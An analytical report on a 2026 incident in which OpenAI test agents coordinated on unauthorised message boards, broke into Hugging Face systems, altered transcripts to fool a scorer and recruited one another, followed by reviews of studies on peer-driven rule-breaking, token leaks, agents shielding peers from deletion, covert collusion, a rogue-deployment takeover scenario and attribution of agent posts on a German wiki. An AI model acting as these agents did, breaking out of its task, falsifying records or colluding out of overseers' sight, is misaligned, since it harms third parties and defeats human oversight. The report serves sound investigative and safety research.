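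These experiments are strong evidence of coordination, because the volunteers put their own tasks at risk after other agents had asked them to. But the agent that had first suggested gathering information from the scorer in this way cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting it, because it decided that the risk to its task was too high.

OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents on some tasks, and believes that the unauthorised communication began when this training carried over to settings where the company had not allowed it. The same training may also explain why agents helped one another when they had nothing to gain, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine the training. The agents' behaviour does not show that they felt loyalty or sympathy towards one another.

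### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

The transcripts suggest that most of the agents had a main aim other than getting the answers to their test, although early accounts said they were after those answers. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described a hack "to steal the answers", and Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons.

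| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To obtain the scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

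The primary motive was learning about the scorer in around 60 of the 100, and finding solutions or other agents' records in roughly 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were hard to separate because an agent might want records of other runs for either purpose. OpenAI still calls agents' attempts to look up solutions "a primary driver" of the incident. The early accounts therefore had some basis, but they could not explain why agents that already had the right flag went on attacking for days.

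On any of these accounts, the harmful goal came from the agents. OpenAI had given them a test to pass, and the instructions made clear that they should use only the intended flaw. The agents added the break-in as a step towards passing. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. His statement carries some weight because his company had reported the intrusion to the police, although OpenAI is a customer of Hugging Face.

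The attack therefore belongs in the lower right-hand cell of the grid. It was also collusion, because OpenAI had not wanted these agents to communicate. An important difference from the invented stock-count example is that OpenAI had assigned these agents to attack software, so the forbidden task was closer to the permitted one.

### What the agents wrote about permission

Many of the transcripts contradict another claim Fortune made in July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues looked for such passages in 10 to 30 transcripts and found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the test.

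Objections sometimes changed what the agents did. When one asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking people into giving access). A different agent avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to take part, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". It also describes an agent that wrote it should not harm real systems, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

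Wijk and colleagues conclude that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. They searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was going on, and none in which an agent did so. One agent noted that there was no user to notify. The agents that made such remarks did not look for another way to report the attack.

### How much the investigators could see

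The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Their agreement with OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues describe the general terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise. OpenAI allowed them to print only thirty passages of the agents' original reasoning, so they paraphrased others.

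METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this pressure affected some of their judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their substantive claims.

The evidence improved a great deal between visits. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only around 30 per cent of the activity in the attack. For the third visit, it supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To test this set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. For 93 of them, they found the exact action that had produced the message, and for another six they probably found the right agent. From this they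 estimate that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigators did not discover until their third visit that agents had succeeded in altering transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained some false entries. If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the public might not have learned of this. An outside investigation that relies on evidence the company selected can therefore miss a central fact, even if the company withholds nothing deliberately.

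All the false entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. The agents that explained their reasons wanted to fool the scorer, not people, but people later used the same altered records to reconstruct the attack. The investigators expect the true number of false entries to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases they already knew about. They cannot rule out more skilful alterations, though they would expect to have seen some intermediate attempts if agents had managed to hide large parts of their activity.

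The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. The model made errors that took time to notice, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, one agent's submission to Hugging Face was plainly deceptive, but the model's account did not make that clear. The messages and actions that the investigators checked by hand are stronger evidence than the percentages based on the model's labels.

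Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 to 13 July. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the origins of the behaviour in training, and whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### What OpenAI's own report adds

OpenAI's technical report covers the weeks before and after that period. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a file it could not reach. The next day, agents began finding such notes, and a first message board developed. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's repairs erased the board, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

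Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI largely concedes this, saying that the leaders of its incident response did not understand the significance of the message board and that some signals could have prompted an earlier response.

After the attack on Hugging Face, agents broke further into OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. This is the clearest evidence that one group's work could help another after the first had stopped. The investigators had no transcripts from that episode and could not check it.

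The two reports agree on which models took part, how the message board began and what the agents wrongly expected of the scorer. They differ on a few details, such as whether the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials had two working ones or 14. Their agreement provides limited confirmation because both rely on OpenAI's data and the investigators' work informed OpenAI's report. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was acting as OpenAI's adviser. Hugging Face's records provide better independent support, though mainly for the break-in. They cannot show how the agents reasoned or who assigned tasks to whom.

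### A serious warning or a faulty test

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has argued in a personal capacity that the case is a major warning and may be the last clear one. She compares it with the publicly known cases of reward hacking (scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend) from six months earlier. In a typical case, a single agent edited a test to make it pass or opened a file of answers. In July, more than a thousand agents tried to falsify the record and ran research projects that outlasted individual agents.

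She wrote that the incident feels more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. She reasons that, within six months of August 2026, agents will probably be able to establish what she calls a rogue deployment, meaning agents that keep running inside the company covertly and against its wishes. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect them, while the company hands over more of its work to AI.

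Another reading is that the case mainly shows what happens when a company gives very persistent agents impossible tasks and removes the safeguards, and so is weak evidence about ordinary use. The best support for this reading comes from OpenAI, although the company does not draw that conclusion and calls the incident a "warning shot". After the attack, it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production. The internal model was also never meant for customers, and only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents joined the board.

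This evidence is useful but limited, because OpenAI reports how much the rate fell but not the rates before and after. If one agent in ten had tried to compromise infrastructure in the original setting, about 20 out of 20,000 would still try after a hundredfold fall. The average rate also matters less when agents can share what they find. One agent's request for help was enough to start the main board, and one agent's discovery brought in hundreds of attackers.

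The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. The agent that left the note in May was trying to get a protein database, and a few days earlier another had tried to get round its restrictions because it could not open the documents for a spreadsheet task. In both cases, OpenAI had accidentally given the agent a task it could not complete. Customers will do the same, if only by forgetting to attach a file. However, customers' agents usually run with production safeguards, which these agents lacked, so the likelihood of this behaviour in ordinary use depends heavily on how well those safeguards work.

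OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Such an alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents, and staff had already let an ExploitGym run continue after receiving an alert about it on 27 June.

Cotra's argument also has weak points. "More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on a test to taking over a company. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they failed to find a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. They rarely tried to deceive people, and much of the attack collapsed when its coordinators stopped running. A takeover would require a sustained effort to hide from people and aims that last beyond a single test, and the investigation found little sign of either. Her forecast assumes that the next change will be as large as the last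 and in the same direction.

But she does not claim that these agents were trying to take over. She argues that they could have hidden much better if they had been trying to fool people rather than a scorer, and that capability is improving quickly. The events of 19 July partly support her argument, because later agents regained access using what earlier ones had left behind. OpenAI's response supports it more strongly, because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's own alert, and by then agents had been using unauthorised boards on and off for two months.

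OpenAI's talk of a warning shot supports her view less than it seems to, because a company can benefit from showing how capable its models are. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". The August report is harder to dismiss as publicity because it records warnings the company failed to act on.

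The two readings conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different places. The hundredfold fall is a reason not to assume that a customer's agents will behave as these did. It offers little reassurance about AI companies' own laboratories, where Cotra's scenario begins. Developers test their most capable models there before release, and in this case they had left out the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI could narrow the disagreement by publishing the rates behind its hundredfold figure and repeating the comparison with groups of agents that can find a shared channel.

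## Testing whether AI agents will follow other agents into harm

One agent in the Hugging Face attack said it went outside its task because the task was impossible and because its peers were doing the same. Its transcript can't show how much each reason mattered, but an experimenter can find out by rerunning the impossible task without the peers.

### How to isolate the influence of other agents

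In the simplest design, researchers give agents the same task under two conditions, with and without other agents, and compare how often they break a rule. If *p*₁ is the share that break it with peers and *p*₀ the share that break it alone, the peers' effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀. An agent may behave differently from one run to the next even when the setup is the same, so each condition needs many runs.

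The rule has to be explicit. An agent that posts a password nobody told it to protect may have shown poor judgement, but it has not followed its peers in breaking a rule. The agent also needs some reason to break the rule, such as a task it can't otherwise finish.

An agent with peers has more text to read, knows that it isn't alone, and may get arguments or offers of help. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) separates some of these factors. It applies a theory from criminology to AI agents, that people learn to break rules from those around them. The peer stayed silent in the control condition and sent either a deviant or an honest message in the others. Since every agent had a peer, any difference between the conditions comes from the message.

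With a silent peer, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated. The deviant message raised this to 66.2 per cent and the honest message lowered it to 55.7 per cent. Few of the models tested were close to these averages. DeepSeek agents cheated in 78.3 per cent of runs with a silent peer, 98.3 per cent after the deviant message and 45.0 per cent after the honest one. Two Claude models never cheated, though more than 90 per cent of their agents read the deviant message. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini cheated nearly every time, so the deviant message could hardly increase their cheating, and the honest message did not restrain them.

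Such an experiment therefore needs several models, and its results should be published for each one, because the overall effect depends on how many of the chosen models can be influenced at all. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* compares agents only with others of the same model, using the odds of cheating, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of cheating. DeepSeek's odds rose from under 4:1 to nearly 60:1. Across all the models, the deviant message multiplied the odds by an estimated 1.96, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.08 to 4.46. The honest message multiplied them by 0.35, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.60. The deviant message's interval comes close to 1, which would mean no effect, so the evidence that it increases cheating is weaker than the evidence that the honest message reduces it.

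### Arguments and examples

In *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, Laurmaa describes an experiment at the security company Check Point that varied what the peers did. An agent on an imaginary finance team had to complete a report, but the file it needed was in a folder its instructions told it not to open. The correct response was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, the agent read a board with updates from ten teammates. The researchers wrote all the teammates' messages themselves, so they could change one thing at a time and repeat each condition hundreds of times.

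| What teammates did | Runs in which the agent opened the folder | Baseline for the same series |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 11% | 33% |
| Argued that a brief look would cost less than the delay | 9% | 33% |
| Asked the agent to return a favour | 17% | 33% |
| One accepted the rule, then broke it | 48% | 33% |
| Four accepted the rule, then broke it | 74% | 44% |
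| Eight accepted the rule, then broke it | 98% | 44% |

The agent followed teammates' examples without being asked to, but direct persuasion backfired. Laurmaa suggests that a teammate who changes course appears to have learned something new, whereas one who urges a violation from the start is easier to recognise as a source of pressure. If so, the agent may have been drawing a conclusion about the rule more than conforming to the group. In some of its explanations, the agent cited an unverified message that the restriction had been lifted, which supports this interpretation. Repeating the test without that message would help to distinguish inference from conformity.

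The 98 per cent figure doesn't predict how often agents at work will break rules. The researchers had adjusted the scenario so that the agent would break the rule about half the time, which makes any influence easy to see. They also tested only one model, which Laurmaa doesn't name. Check Point sells a product that controls what agents can do. Still, rule-breaking rose steadily with the number of teammates, which is good evidence that this model responded to them.

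In more than 400 violations that followed a teammate's change of course, the agent never gave a teammate as a reason, and in about 90 per cent it gave no explanation. A transcript that doesn't mention other agents is therefore weak evidence that they had no influence. An investigator also needs to know which messages the agent had read, and in what order.

### AE Studio's forum of 24 agents

The software company AE Studio ran a test inspired by the Hugging Face attack. According to HeadTopics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests*, agents running on nine models had to repair a faulty pricing service. Each held a secret token, which works like a password, and had explicit instructions not to share it. The agents could use a forum of 24 other agents, who would help a tested agent only if it posted its token and ran their installation script.

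In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15 per cent of the time and ran the script 24 per cent of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the rates were 2 per cent and zero.

The certainty of these differences depends partly on the size of the control group, which neither HeadTopics nor TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* gives. The group must have had at least 41 agents, because at least one control agent leaked its token, and one leak in a smaller group would round to more than the published 2 per cent. The intervals below assume that 27 of the 181 agents posted the token and 43 ran the script, the whole numbers closest to the published rates.

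| Assumed size of control group | Extra token leaks, 95% interval | Extra script runs, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 41 runs | 1 to 19 points | 14 to 30 points |
| 181 runs | 7 to 19 points | 18 to 30 points |

Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, though the effect on token leaks could be small. The true uncertainty is greater than the table suggests, because its figures were calculated as if all runs were independent, and repeated runs of one model tend to give similar results. If the control group had a different mix of models, that would also explain some of the difference.

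The cause of the difference is less clear. The 24 agents were a crowd, but they also made a demand and offered help. Neither article says whether the ordinary forum asked for a token or offered a script to run. If it did neither, the control shows only that agents seldom volunteer secrets, and the test can't separate the influence of a crowd from that of a tempting offer. Adding a condition in which a single web page makes the same demand in return for the same solution would help.

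The agents had an explicit order to protect the token, but neither article reports an order not to run scripts, and programming agents often run installation scripts in ordinary work. The larger figure of 24 per cent may therefore reflect carelessness about an untrusted source more than willingness to break a rule.

AE Studio told some agents that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed. Of these agents, 34 per cent ran the script, compared with 19 per cent of the others. If the two groups together make up the 181 trials, about a third of the agents received the threat, and the confidence interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 29 percentage points. The threat probably made agents more likely to run the script, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

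A few models account for much of the result, so the headline rates of 15 and 24 per cent would have been different with another selection of models. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, said that most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, but a model that normally complies about 6 per cent of the time could still refuse all 50 by chance about one time in twenty. Providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither received a complete score. HeadTopics reports that the Claude model declined the task altogether.

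De Lucena blames open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because their safeguards are harder to enforce. TechRadar stresses price instead. The published results aren't enough to choose between these explanations, since the two models that leaked most are both open-weight and cheaper than GPT-6.1-Sol. Separate rates for Kimi K3, another open-weight model in the test, would help.

A smaller set of runs may be the most relevant to deployed agents. In 49 runs where the instructions did not mention the forum, agents still opened it in 80 per cent and signed up in 59 per cent. Three agents (6 per cent) posted the token and five (10 per cent) ran the script. There were too few runs to establish that these rates are lower than in the main test, but they do show that an agent may find and join such a forum without being directed to it. A deployed agent would leak a secret only if it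 held one and could reach a group that wanted it. Following AE Studio's advice to keep secret keys out of agents' reach removes the first condition, whatever the true rate is.

Agents rarely volunteered what they had done. Of the 43 that shared the token, eight told their users without prompting, and all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are too large to come from the main trials alone, so they must include other runs. Together with Check Point's result, they suggest that asking an agent directly is a reasonable way to learn what it did, but works poorly for finding out who influenced it.

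### Irregular's simulated office

Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, published *Emergent Cyber Behavior* in March 2026. The report is about agents working as colleagues, whereas the pressure in AE Studio's test came from strangers. Irregular's researchers built a network for an invented firm, MegaCorp, and gave agents routine office work there.

In one scenario, researchers instructed a lead agent to be ruthless about requirements and "not take no for an answer". A user then asked when the chief executive would step down. The answer appeared only in a restricted document, and the lead agent sent a subordinate agent to get it. When the subordinate reported that it did not have access, the lead agent told it that "the board is FURIOUS", though the user had said nothing of the kind, and ordered it to exploit weaknesses in the system. The subordinate did so and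 obtained the document.

In another scenario, one agent wrote social media posts and a second reviewed and published them. A malicious user asked for a post containing a password and claimed that management had approved it. The reviewer usually refused, but in some runs the writer persuaded it that the decision was not theirs to make, and the two then worked together to get the password past a filter meant to stop leaks. In a third scenario, a single agent that had been instructed to make sure its tasks succeeded switched off a server's defences to complete a malicious user's download.

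On its website, Irregular summarises the three scenarios with the words "No one asked them to" and says there was no adversarial prompting. That description fits the search for the restricted document. In the other two, a malicious user wanted the harmful result and the agents supplied the means, so those scenarios belong with human-directed attacks.

Irregular lists four contributing factors: the freedom to run any command, instructions that encourage initiative, obstacles or cues that draw an agent's attention to security, and "multi-agent feedback loops", in which two blocked agents push each other to keep trying. The experiments show that a feedback loop can occur, but not that it makes an attack more likely, because the report gives no rates or numbers of runs and does not compare the pair with a single agent attempting the same task. The agent that switched off the server's defences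 had no partner, so insistent instructions may be enough by themselves.

Testing single agents and pairs, each with neutral and with insistent instructions, would separate the effect of a second agent from the effect of insistence. If a second agent amplifies the effect of insistence, insistent instructions should raise the rate of violations more for pairs than for single agents.

The report's two examples from real use also describe no second agent. In one, an agent got round an access barrier, and in the other, a model took login tokens that it found. Both support the claim that agents sometimes treat a security barrier as an obstacle to their task. For a company that deploys agents, the experiment is most useful as a warning about wording, because ordinary instructions often urge an agent to persist. The experiment can't show how often the company's own agents would do the same.

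### Secret messages and pricing agents

Early research on collusion between language models tested whether they were able to collude. In 2024, Motwani and co-authors formally described secret collusion, in which agents hide information they are not supposed to share inside messages that look harmless to an overseer. They found that most models of the time had little of the skill this requires, though GPT-4 did noticeably better than the others. Those models are now several generations old, so their low scores don't show that current models lack the skill. A test of skill also can't show whether agents would collude without being asked.

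Neves and Bussmann (2026) had agents based on language models set prices in a simulated Bertrand duopoly, a market in which two sellers compete on price. In the textbook version, both sell the same product and customers buy from the cheaper seller, so each gains by undercutting the other until the price falls to cost. The agents kept prices above the competitive level without being instructed to. When they could communicate, they also produced text that imitated concern about collusion.

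This doesn't mean that agents would agree to attack someone. A seller that keeps its price high is serving its assigned goal, and its instructions may contain no rule against doing so. The results also differed between English and Portuguese, so there is reason to doubt that any particular price would carry over to a real market. But the researchers know exactly what instructions the sellers had, unlike those who studied the German petrol stations.

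Testing whether agents achieve more by communicating does not show whether they will break rules together. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same permitted task, finding vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents working in parallel. The agents on the forum also reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decisions. Any advantage over the parallel agents could therefore have come from the reviewing as well as from the forum.

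### Protecting other agents and obeying them

In the Hugging Face attack, some agents gave up their own chance of success after recruiters asked them to. A study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested related behaviour without recruiters. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that agents used various tactics to keep other agents from being deleted, even when this conflicted with their assigned task and nobody had told them to.

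Resisting the deletion of another agent doesn't by itself show solidarity, because an agent might resist deleting anything that looks valuable or hard to replace. An experimenter could check by asking it to delete a database of similar importance. If it resisted just as often, its resistance couldn't be explained by the other target being an agent. Whatever the motive, the operator faces the same practical risk that an agent assigned to shut down others may not do it. How likely that is in a deployed system also depends on whether the agent has the access it would need to interfere.

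When an orchestrator gives a harmful order, a subordinate that refuses can stop that part of the work. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) sorts subordinates' responses into refusal, partial execution and full execution. In partial execution, the agent does peripheral work but withholds the harmful core. The grader must judge the response against the original harmful task. If the orchestrator rewords an order to look innocent and the subordinate carries it out in a way that serves the harmful aim, the response counts as full execution.

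That is a sensible way to measure harm, but it doesn't measure obedience well because it counts agents that recognised the harm together with agents that could not have. In GTG-1002, subordinates saw only fragments of the attack, so a model that reliably refuses openly harmful orders in a laboratory could still have done that work. To predict what a deployed subordinate will do, testers have to show it only as much of the plan as a real orchestrator would, and report separately how often it noticed the harm.

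Researchers can also make laboratory tests more like ordinary use by giving up some control. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* reports a study in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Some of the interactions were friendly and others hostile. The eleven documented cases include agents obeying people who were not their owners and unsafe practices spreading from one agent to another. The setting resembles a real deployment more than a scripted message board does, but the researchers were looking for failures and chose which ones to write up. Their cases therefore can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, though they do show which ones are worth testing for under controlled conditions.

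## Deciding whether machines or people acted

**Attribution** means establishing who or what carried out an act, and at whose direction. The first step is to determine whether people typed the messages, an ordinary script copied them from a list, or AI agents wrote them while working on a task. Researchers running a laboratory test know which messages came from an AI agent because they started the agent. Someone who finds thousands of odd posts on a public website has only the posts and possibly the site's logs.

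If AI agents were responsible, an investigator still has to find out which company's model they ran on and who was running them. The same evidence can be strong for one question and useless for another. For example, a post that only a language model could have written doesn't show who started the model.

### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence that a machine acted is stronger when a person would need more money, effort or inside knowledge to fake it. A real agent can leave little or no evidence of a given kind, so the absence of that evidence does not show that a person acted. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

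| Evidence | How a person could fake it | How an AI agent could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description, such as an account that calls itself a bot | By typing the claim | Its operator gave it a human name |
| Style | By imitating a chatbot or pasting in its text | It writes short notes or copies the style of other users |
| Speed and volume | By running an ordinary script | It posts once, or waits between posts |
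| Network origin | By renting a server from the same provider | It runs on a home computer |
| Agreement with a known task | By learning the details of the task and copying them | It posts nothing about its task |
| The developer's transcripts or confirmation | By altering the records, or misreporting them from inside the company | Nobody kept a transcript, or only the operator has one |

This ranking of evidence is a rule of thumb, and the amount of evidence also matters. Speed ranks below network origin, but ten thousand coherent replies in a minute are better evidence of a machine than one visit from a data centre.

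Few people can forge a developer's records, but agents falsified some in the Hugging Face attack. Developers also have no record of what an open-weight model does when someone downloads it and runs it on their own computer.

### The posts on DseWiki

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki (a website that visitors can edit) for software developers. People had almost stopped using it, with about 20 edits in a decade. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd, Kitts and Larsen, 4 September 2026) reports that AI agents turned it into a message board. The paper describes roughly 18,000 posts, most of them on DseWiki, under more than 3,700 names. One agent can use several names, so the number of agents may have been quite different.

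The posts began on 24 May with lists of links. On 16 June the authors started writing to one another, and they made around 13,000 edits over the next week. They stopped on 22 June, apart from a last flurry on 1 and 2 July.

About half of the usernames, including "OpenAIResearcher", seemed to refer to OpenAI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, which summarises reporting by Reuters. This was a good reason to investigate further, but little more, since whoever wrote the posts also chose the names. At least one name on the site was deceptive. According to *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki*, a report by the news agency dpa, the agents created an account with a name almost identical to that of a DseWiki administrator to pose as him.

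The style of the messages did not settle the question either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge researcher who read some of them, told Reuters that they resembled "the operation of some sort of underground network". That is a fair description, but people staging such a network would try to give the same impression.

The 13,000 edits made in a week average one every 47 seconds, day and night. One person could not have typed them, but a simple script could have posted far more, so speed alone does not show that AI agents were responsible. Whoever was posting also reacted to events on the site, which is stronger evidence. When an administrator began deleting pages, they noticed and made backup copies, and according to dpa he could not delete posts as fast as new ones appeared. A script that copies from a list would not have reacted to him, and a few people working in shifts would have struggled to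 keep up the pace while reading and answering one another. Together, the pace and the reactions make AI agents by far the most likely authors, though neither is evidence of whose agents they were.

Von Arx and colleagues relied mainly on the logs of the site, DseWiki. Of about 17,000 edits that appeared to come from agents, 98.5 per cent came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud computing service. OpenAI uses Azure heavily, but so do many other organisations, and anyone with a credit card can rent a server there, so the logs do not establish who ran the agents. Research on propaganda networks has run into the same limit. According to *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, by a former researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, Twitter might conclude from network addresses and login patterns that a group of accounts was operating from China, but this evidence did not always establish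 who ran the accounts or whether the government directed them.

Within minutes of an edit from Azure, the same page usually received requests from a second set of addresses, which belonged to the tool that ChatGPT uses to open web pages. The logs for June alone contain 380,901 of these requests, or nearly nine a minute. A prankster could produce a few by asking ChatGPT to read the wiki, but to produce this many would have to keep asking around the clock for a month. The requests are therefore good evidence that the agents ran on OpenAI's models.

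Some of the visits in the logs came from people. From 21 June, the pages received visits from 13 addresses that a public registry lists under OpenAI's name, and the browsing was uneven, as is typical of a human reader. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to employees because the browsing from them was similar, which is weaker evidence than a registry listing. The agents stopped posting the day after the first of these visits.

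It is tempting to conclude that OpenAI found its own agents and switched them off. But OpenAI could also have found a customer's agents and closed the customer's account. Von Arx and colleagues take this possibility seriously and give several reasons for doubting it:

- running so many agents for six weeks would have been unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company;
- the tasks looked like training or test material, but the researchers could not find them in public;
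- the agents tried methods of attack that OpenAI's safeguards for customers would probably have blocked.

These arguments are reasonable but not decisive, because a large company could afford the cost, organisations other than OpenAI write private tests, and safeguards sometimes fail.

The researchers also worked out the agents' task from the posts. Each agent seems to have had a series of questions, usually five, to answer by searching the web. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes, then about a minute for a later question. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so asking other agents could help. The odd dates in the usernames also fit this explanation, and a prankster would have had little reason to invent them. "OAIResearchMar26", for example, contains a date two months before the first post.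 The researchers infer that each agent had been told it was running on a different, randomly chosen day.

The researchers derived the task from the same posts that it is supposed to explain, so this is still not agreement with a *known* task. It is strong evidence of a common source that so many posts are consistent, but it isn't enough to identify that source. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, anyone could compare the agents' behaviour with the published description of ExploitGym.

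OpenAI's own statements removed most of the doubt about who acted. Before publication, the company told Reuters that it could not meaningfully respond to a report it had not seen. But according to Reuters, its spokesperson also said that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack. A company can hardly rule out a connection with activity it knows nothing about, so this reply was some evidence that OpenAI already knew of the activity. After publication, OpenAI confirmed on X that the activity came from its agents. It had little to gain by confessing falsely, and the natural reading of its statement is that no outside customer was responsible.

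According to dpa, OpenAI did not comment on the details, so the numbers of posts and names and the account of what the agents were trying to do still depend on the four researchers. They acknowledge that they could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki. OpenAI would also have the agents' reasoning.

The confirmation came weeks after OpenAI officials learned of the incident, according to a Reuters report quoted in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). If the researchers are right about the addresses, some employees had seen the pages nearly eleven weeks before publication. A developer's silence about a suspected case is therefore poor evidence that its agents were not involved.

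Anyone who has read the researchers' report can now imitate the posts, including the usernames. A message in the same style from after 4 September 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence that a machine wrote it than one that appears in a site's logs for May or June.

### Adding up the evidence

A long list of clues can look more convincing than it is. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, gives a way to check. The investigator starts with prior odds, meaning how likely the claim seemed before the new evidence, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue:

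likelihood ratio = probability of the clue if AI agents acted ÷ probability of the clue if people acted

A ratio of 1 means that the clue is equally likely either way and should change nobody's mind.

The numbers in this example are invented. A small website receives a flood of posts, and its owner puts the odds that AI agents wrote them, rather than people with ordinary software, at 1 to 4. The posts arrived very fast, which happens in every flood caused by agents but only 20 per cent of those caused by people, so it is 5 times as likely with agents. They came from a cloud provider, which is also true of every flood caused by agents but only 10 per cent of those caused by people, so it is 10 times as likely with agents. The accounts also call themselves AI, which happens in 60 per cent of floods caused by agents and 50 per cent of those caused by people, so it is only 1.2 times as likely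 with agents.

1/4 × 5 × 10 × 1.2 = 15

The odds are now 15 to 1 in favour of AI agents, a probability of about 94 per cent. This calculation treats speed and cloud address as unrelated, which would mean that only 2 in every 100 floods caused by people have both. But someone who rents a cloud server for this purpose probably does so to run a fast script. If all 10 floods from cloud servers are also fast, both clues appear in 10 of every 100 floods caused by people, and their combined ratio is 10 instead of 50.

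1/4 × 10 × 1.2 = 3

The odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent, although no piece of evidence has changed. An owner who began with odds of 1 to 40 would end at 3 to 10 and should still think people were responsible.

A person who wanted to frame OpenAI could have arranged both the usernames and the Azure addresses on DseWiki. The visits by OpenAI employees are more independent evidence, because a prankster could not have made them. But thousands of pages written under usernames containing "OpenAI" might have drawn employees there no matter who wrote them.

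The ratios also depend on which explanations an investigator is comparing. ChatGPT's page requests are strong evidence that agents, rather than pranksters, wrote the posts. But the same requests have a ratio close to 1 when the question is whether OpenAI or one of its customers ran the agents, because a customer's agents could have used the same tool. Visits by OpenAI employees could also have a ratio close to 1, since OpenAI would investigate a customer's misuse too. An investigator could therefore prove that the posts came from OpenAI's models and still know little about who was running them.

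In early 2026, a claim that AI agents had secretly taken over an obscure wiki would have deserved considerable doubt. By 25 September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI's agents had been disclosed in two months. Anthropic, Google and Meta had also found similar behaviour by their own agents. All of this makes a new claim about agents more plausible, but the other companies' findings make it less safe to assume that the agents are OpenAI's.

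### What outsiders could establish about other sites

Kenneth Russell DeGraff, an independent researcher, searched elsewhere for the codes, document numbers and links in the DseWiki data and found them on at least six public sites, according to the Russian business news site Inc. One US Securities and Exchange Commission web address appeared on both a Massachusetts school wiki and a service run by the University of Toronto. A Polish text-sharing site and a wiki about games linked to the same two US budget documents.

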